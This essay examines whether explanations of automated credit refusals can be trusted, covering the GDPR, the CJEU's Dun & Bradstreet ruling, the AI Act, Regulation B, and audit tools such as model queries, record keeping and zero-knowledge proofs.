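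The task may explain some of the difference from the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check whether an explanation follows from the text. Nobody can work out from a student's record whether he passed. The LSAT explanations would have been equally useful if the model had chosen its answers for unrelated reasons, because readers were checking only the argument.

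## What can a regulator or auditor do with an explanation supplied by the deployer?

Neither a regulator nor an applicant can tell whether a lender's explanation is true just by reading it, but the regulator may have legal powers to demand records or run the model. She can then check the explanation, although she will often learn more by testing the decisions directly. If she lacks that access, she mainly learns what the lender was willing to put in writing.

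### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

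Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have a particular decision explained, because it mentions an "explanation" only in a recital, which isn't binding. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. It refused to disclose more, citing a trade secret.

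(A scoring company can be subject to these rules even if its client makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the client relies heavily on it.)

The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

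An observation can therefore satisfy Article 15, and the Court's example is close to a counterfactual explanation. A mechanistic explanation satisfies it only if an ordinary person can follow it. A justification is not enough by itself, although some legal scholars had read the GDPR as requiring companies to justify automated decisions rather than explain them. A defence of prudent lending, for example, does not describe what the company "actually applied". But the Court left the national court to judge whether its example was sufficient, and did not specify which changes to the data a company has to mention.

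The Austrian court had also asked whether CK should receive enough information to check that the explanation was accurate. An expert appointed by the court thought she should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's. The CJEU did not adopt this list. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. The court or authority may then be the only outsider able to check the explanation.

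The word "solely" also limits the right. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt that the right is effective because so many decisions fall outside these rules. For example, a lender might argue that the GDPR's provision doesn't apply because an employee considered each score before refusing an applicant.

### The AI Act and consumer credit

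Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those decisions, because it applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of" an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

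An explanation of the system's role has to include facts about what happened, such as whether a low score led to automatic refusal or was one of several things an employee considered. The "main elements of the decision" could also include the deployer's grounds for it, so a justification might be part of the explanation. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A justification that concealed the reason for a refusal would not enable them to do that.

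It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. Article 86 is not among the provisions with a later date, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date too. But under the amendment, the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the same date for the requirements on systems put to those uses.

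A person who asked for an explanation in December 2026 could argue that the list already exists and Article 86 already applies. The deployer could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. It could also cite the amended Article 111, which says the Act covers high-risk systems in use before then only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, Article 111 would exempt a private company's existing model from Article 86 even after December 2027. The deployer seems to have the stronger argument, although a court might be reluctant to make a right that is formally in force so hard to use.

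Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms, but Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that for credit, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. National laws were due to apply that provision from 20 November 2026. Under it, a borrower whose assessment involves automated processing of personal data can request a clear and comprehensible explanation from the lender, including the logic and risks of that processing and its effects on the decision.

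Górski thinks that lenders should also have to give a legal justification. He argues that technical explanations often comply formally with the rules but give borrowers nothing they can use. A justification would help a regulator too, because the directive limits the assessment to relevant financial and economic circumstances. A lender that justified a refusal by citing the applicant's friends on social media would be admitting to a violation. But a lender that had used such data could still justify the refusal by citing debt, so the regulator would also need to know what determined the decision.

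### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be the factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. The rule therefore requires a faithful observation, and neither a justification nor a mechanistic explanation can replace it.

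In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act should no longer cover disparate impact, meaning policies that disadvantage a group without intentionally treating its members differently. The proposal did not change the Act's duty to give reasons. But evidence about which information a model used would become more important, because unequal approval rates would no longer be enough to start a case under the Act.

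The four rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Observation | Justification | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Can be enough | Not enough alone | Enough only if concise and intelligible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably necessary, to describe the system's role | May be part of the answer | Not required |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Probably necessary, to describe the effects on the decision | Necessary in Górski's view, though the text does not mention it | Not required in full |
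| US Regulation B | Required | Not enough, and not required | Not required |

### Choosing among true explanations

A lender can comply with such rules and still mislead, because it chooses which true statement to send. Suppose that its model refuses an applicant, and that any one of these changes would have led to approval:

- £6,000 more income
- £4,000 less debt
- two more years in her current job
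- an address in a different district

The lender sends her the first statement. It is true, and she may find it useful, but the fourth statement would have worried a regulator more.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable for enforcing the law. In a cooperative setting, such as a developer debugging her own model, the person producing the explanation wants it to be as revealing as possible, whereas in an adversarial one, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue, the bank has an interest in giving a reason that is hard to contest. They add that people have more incentive to be honest when they expect to deal with each other again, but a refused applicant often has only one exchange with the bank. A regulator deals with the same bank repeatedly,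 though this helps only if she can find out when it has misled her.

The bank has many explanations to choose from. Using a common type of model and a standard dataset of German borrowers with 20 features per person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. They also applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person's income, and the results differed markedly. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of twelve inputs, whereas a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest weight to the ninth. Each method also has settings to choose, such as the size of LIME's neighbourhood.

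The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations of the same prediction for each model. For the German borrowers, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even though both models had made the same decision about the person. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. An auditor with only the explanations might not have noticed that the second classifier had learned nothing useful.

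A further choice is whom to compare the applicant with. The commentary on Regulation B happens to illustrate this, because it accepts two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose that the pass mark is 60 and that a refused applicant scored 45:

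| | Income | Debt | Time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 24 | 25 | 12 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 22 | 14 | 68 |

She lost the most points on debt (10) compared with people who only just passed, but on income (12) compared with all applicants. The lender can name either debt or income as the main reason without breaking the rule or changing the model.

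Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model usually has no unique true reason for its decision, so nobody can show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. This is convincing for claims about how much each input contributed, because the answer depends on which comparison is used. It is less convincing for claims about what the model would have decided if the inputs had been different. Running the bank's model can settle whether it would have approved the applicant with £6,000 more income, although the bank can still choose which question of this kind to answer.

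A deployer may also deceive a regulator. Researchers have shown that a deployer can produce a fair-looking explanation for a biased model, so a regulator cannot treat such an explanation as evidence that the model is fair, even if it came from a well-known method.

### What each level of access allows

An auditor may have one explanation, a large collection of them, permission to run the model on any input she likes, or the model itself with its code and training data. This determines which questions she can answer:

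| Question | One explanation | Many explanations | Free queries | Model, code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation contain what the law requires? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Would the stated change have reversed the decision? | No | Sometimes, if a similar case contradicts it | Yes | Yes |
| Did the deployer leave out a factor that mattered? | No | Rarely | Yes, for factors she tests | Yes, for factors she tests |
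| Did the stated method produce the explanation? | No | No | Sometimes, if she can repeat it | Yes |
| Did this model make the original decision? | No | No | Only if she can compare old decisions | Yes, if the deployer kept records |

A single explanation is enough to show that a letter is uninformative, for example if it says only that the applicant's score was too low. It may also reveal a mistake in the applicant's data if it states the data. Here the interests of lender and applicant partly coincide, since neither gains from a mistyped income. Bordt and colleagues go too far in calling such explanations pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings, at least when the explanations include correct and relevant data.

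Pooling explanations lets an auditor look for contradictions. If one applicant was told by letter that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the auditor can look for a similar applicant who earned £46,000 and was refused. As Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed, explanations that apply to very few people leave little to compare. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 letters, each with a claim that covers one applicant in 10,000. She can compare each letter with the decisions on the other 999 applicants, so she should expect about 100 useful comparisons (1,000 × 999 / 10,000). If each claim covers only one applicant in a million, she should expect about one.

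Letting the auditor query the model freely is a much greater improvement. Suppose she picks 60 refusal letters at random. Each letter gives an income that would have led to approval, so she reruns the model on each application with that income. If 5% of the lender's letters were false, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). All 60 are true. She then restores the original incomes, changes only the district, and finds that the model approves 18 of the 60. The letters were accurate but omitted the district, even though changing it alone would have reversed 30% of the refusals.

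Bordt and colleagues make the same point in general terms. They call the explanations redundant because an auditor must be able to query the model even to check that an explanation is consistent with it, and with that access she can look for discrimination directly, for example by calculating approval rates on her own dataset or running paired tests. She should design the tests herself, because the deployer has no incentive to choose ones that make it look bad.

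The letters aren't needed to find out how the model treats people, but they are still evidence about the lender. Under Regulation B, a lender may not leave out a principal reason, so the 18 letters that didn't mention the district could themselves be violations. The auditor would need both the letters and the queries to establish this. A letter also commits the lender to a claim about what mattered, which makes it harder for the lender to give a different account in court.

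Queries have limits too. The auditor must know which inputs the model takes. The approval rates she measures describe the applicants in her dataset, who may differ from the lender's real customers. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how many legally relevant properties an auditor can assess this way, and even extensive queries cannot certify that a deceptive deployer's model is fair.

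An auditor who has the code and training data can check whether the lender applied its explanation method correctly and with sensible settings. She can also retrain the model with different settings, or examine which people the data left out. But she cannot prove that one of two reasonable explanations is the correct one. It would also be hard to argue that the lender chose the wrong type of model if its model predicted repayment accurately. Bordt and colleagues suspect that many auditors would lack the resources to make full use of this access.

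European authorities already have some of these powers. As the CJEU notes, the GDPR lets a supervisory authority obtain all the information that its tasks require, and binds its staff to professional secrecy. An authority could plausibly use this power to demand the results of test runs as well as existing documents. The European Parliament and Council's amended AI Act gives bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, a narrower power. They can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the AI market, which must request it from the deployer if necessary. The documentation may describe the deployer's own tests, but this power doesn't let those bodies choose new ones.

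### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator can limit a lender's choice of explanations by requiring the lender to commit to a method before seeing any applications. The lender with four possible letters might have to report, always in the same order, the smallest change in each input that would have reversed the decision on its own. The letter would then mention the address whenever a different one would have reversed the decision. For a score based on comparisons, the rule would have to specify the comparison group, since comparing an applicant with those who just passed rather than with all applicants can change the main reason.

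Such a rule takes little work to apply but is hard to write well. Listing every change would make letters longer, and reporting only the nearest one might point an applicant to something she cannot change. A fixed method may also prove poor, so the regulator needs a way to revise it without letting each lender switch at will.

The rule should also cover how applicants may interpret the result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) discusses an applicant who receives a counterfactual explanation and tries to act on it, assuming it will still be valid when she is two years older. With a complex model this may be false, because being older could change the decision again. A lender could test for this by running the model on her application with the explanation's changes made and her age increased, then state in the letter how long the explanation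 stays valid.

Even if a regulator fixes the explanation method, the lender can still choose the model, and models that make nearly the same decisions can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues think anyone unwilling to accept this discretion would have to ban black boxes and require models that people can read. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that tested this in an adversarial setting.

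### Keeping records of decisions

If a lender has replaced its model since refusing a loan last year, an auditor who queries the current model may learn little about that refusal. To repeat the decision, she needs the exact input, the model version, the output, and the explanation with the settings that produced it. For a language model, she also needs the full prompt and the settings that control randomness.

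In CK's case, the Austrian court saw clear signs that the information she had received did not match the profile behind the refusal. The CJEU held that if the two differed, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the real result. A record of the score the company sent to the phone operator, and of the rule that produced it, would show whether the information matched the profile.

The case also shows how long records may need to be kept. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the CJEU gave its answer more than five years later. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, a duty postponed until December 2027. Regulation B requires American lenders to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months after telling the consumer the result. Neither period would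 have covered CK's entire dispute, unless the lender had to preserve records once it knew of a complaint.

Storing the applications costs less than keeping every retired model and its supporting software working. Records also create a privacy risk, because checking one person's score may require other people's data. The Court's solution of giving disputed material to an authority or judge reduces this risk. But a deployer could alter records before handing them over, so a regulator also needs some way to detect changes.

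### Cryptographic proof

A regulator can use cryptography to check whether a model has been changed. Before using the model, the lender computes a short string, called a cryptographic hash, from the model's file and deposits it with the regulator. Nobody can work out the model from the hash, but in practice any change to the file would produce a different hash. If the lender later hands over a file, the regulator can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same model. This costs almost nothing and also works for decision records.

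A zero-knowledge proof also lets the lender prove a statement about the model without handing it over. The lender could attach a proof to each refusal letter showing that the model matching the deposited string produced the refusal from the applicant's data, and that the explanation came from applying the agreed method to that model. An applicant's software could check the proof without learning the model's parameters. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues demonstrated this approach in 2025 for versions of LIME, with neural networks and random forests.

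A proof that the lender computed the explanation correctly would address the conflict between explanation and trade secrets, but it takes a lot of computing. Proving that a computation was done correctly takes much more work than doing it, and LIME may run the model thousands of times for one explanation. The work also grows with the size of the model, so the method suits a small credit model far better than a large language model. Because LIME samples at random, the proof also has to show that the lender did not keep drawing samples until it got a result it liked.

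The proof would establish only that the stated method produced the explanation from the stated model. If that method reports one sufficient change and omits the district, the letter will omit the district even though the proof is valid. The proof also cannot show that the data about the applicant were correct, or that the lender had good reason to use them. It is therefore most useful when the regulator has specified the method.

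### Letting the auditor choose the question

A simpler safeguard is to let someone other than the lender decide which change to test. A refused applicant might ask what would have happened if she had lived elsewhere, and the lender would have to run the model and report the answer. The regulator could repeat a sample of these runs to check the answers. This addresses the discretion that Bordt and colleagues identified, because the lender no longer chooses among a hundred true statements.

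Most applicants wouldn't know what to ask about a lender's model. With enough answers, a competitor could build an approximate copy of the model, and a dishonest applicant could learn which false entry would get her a loan. A lender could protect the model by limiting each applicant to a few questions about her own application, but then she couldn't detect a pattern across applications. A regulator bound by secrecy could ask about thousands of applications at much less risk to the lender.
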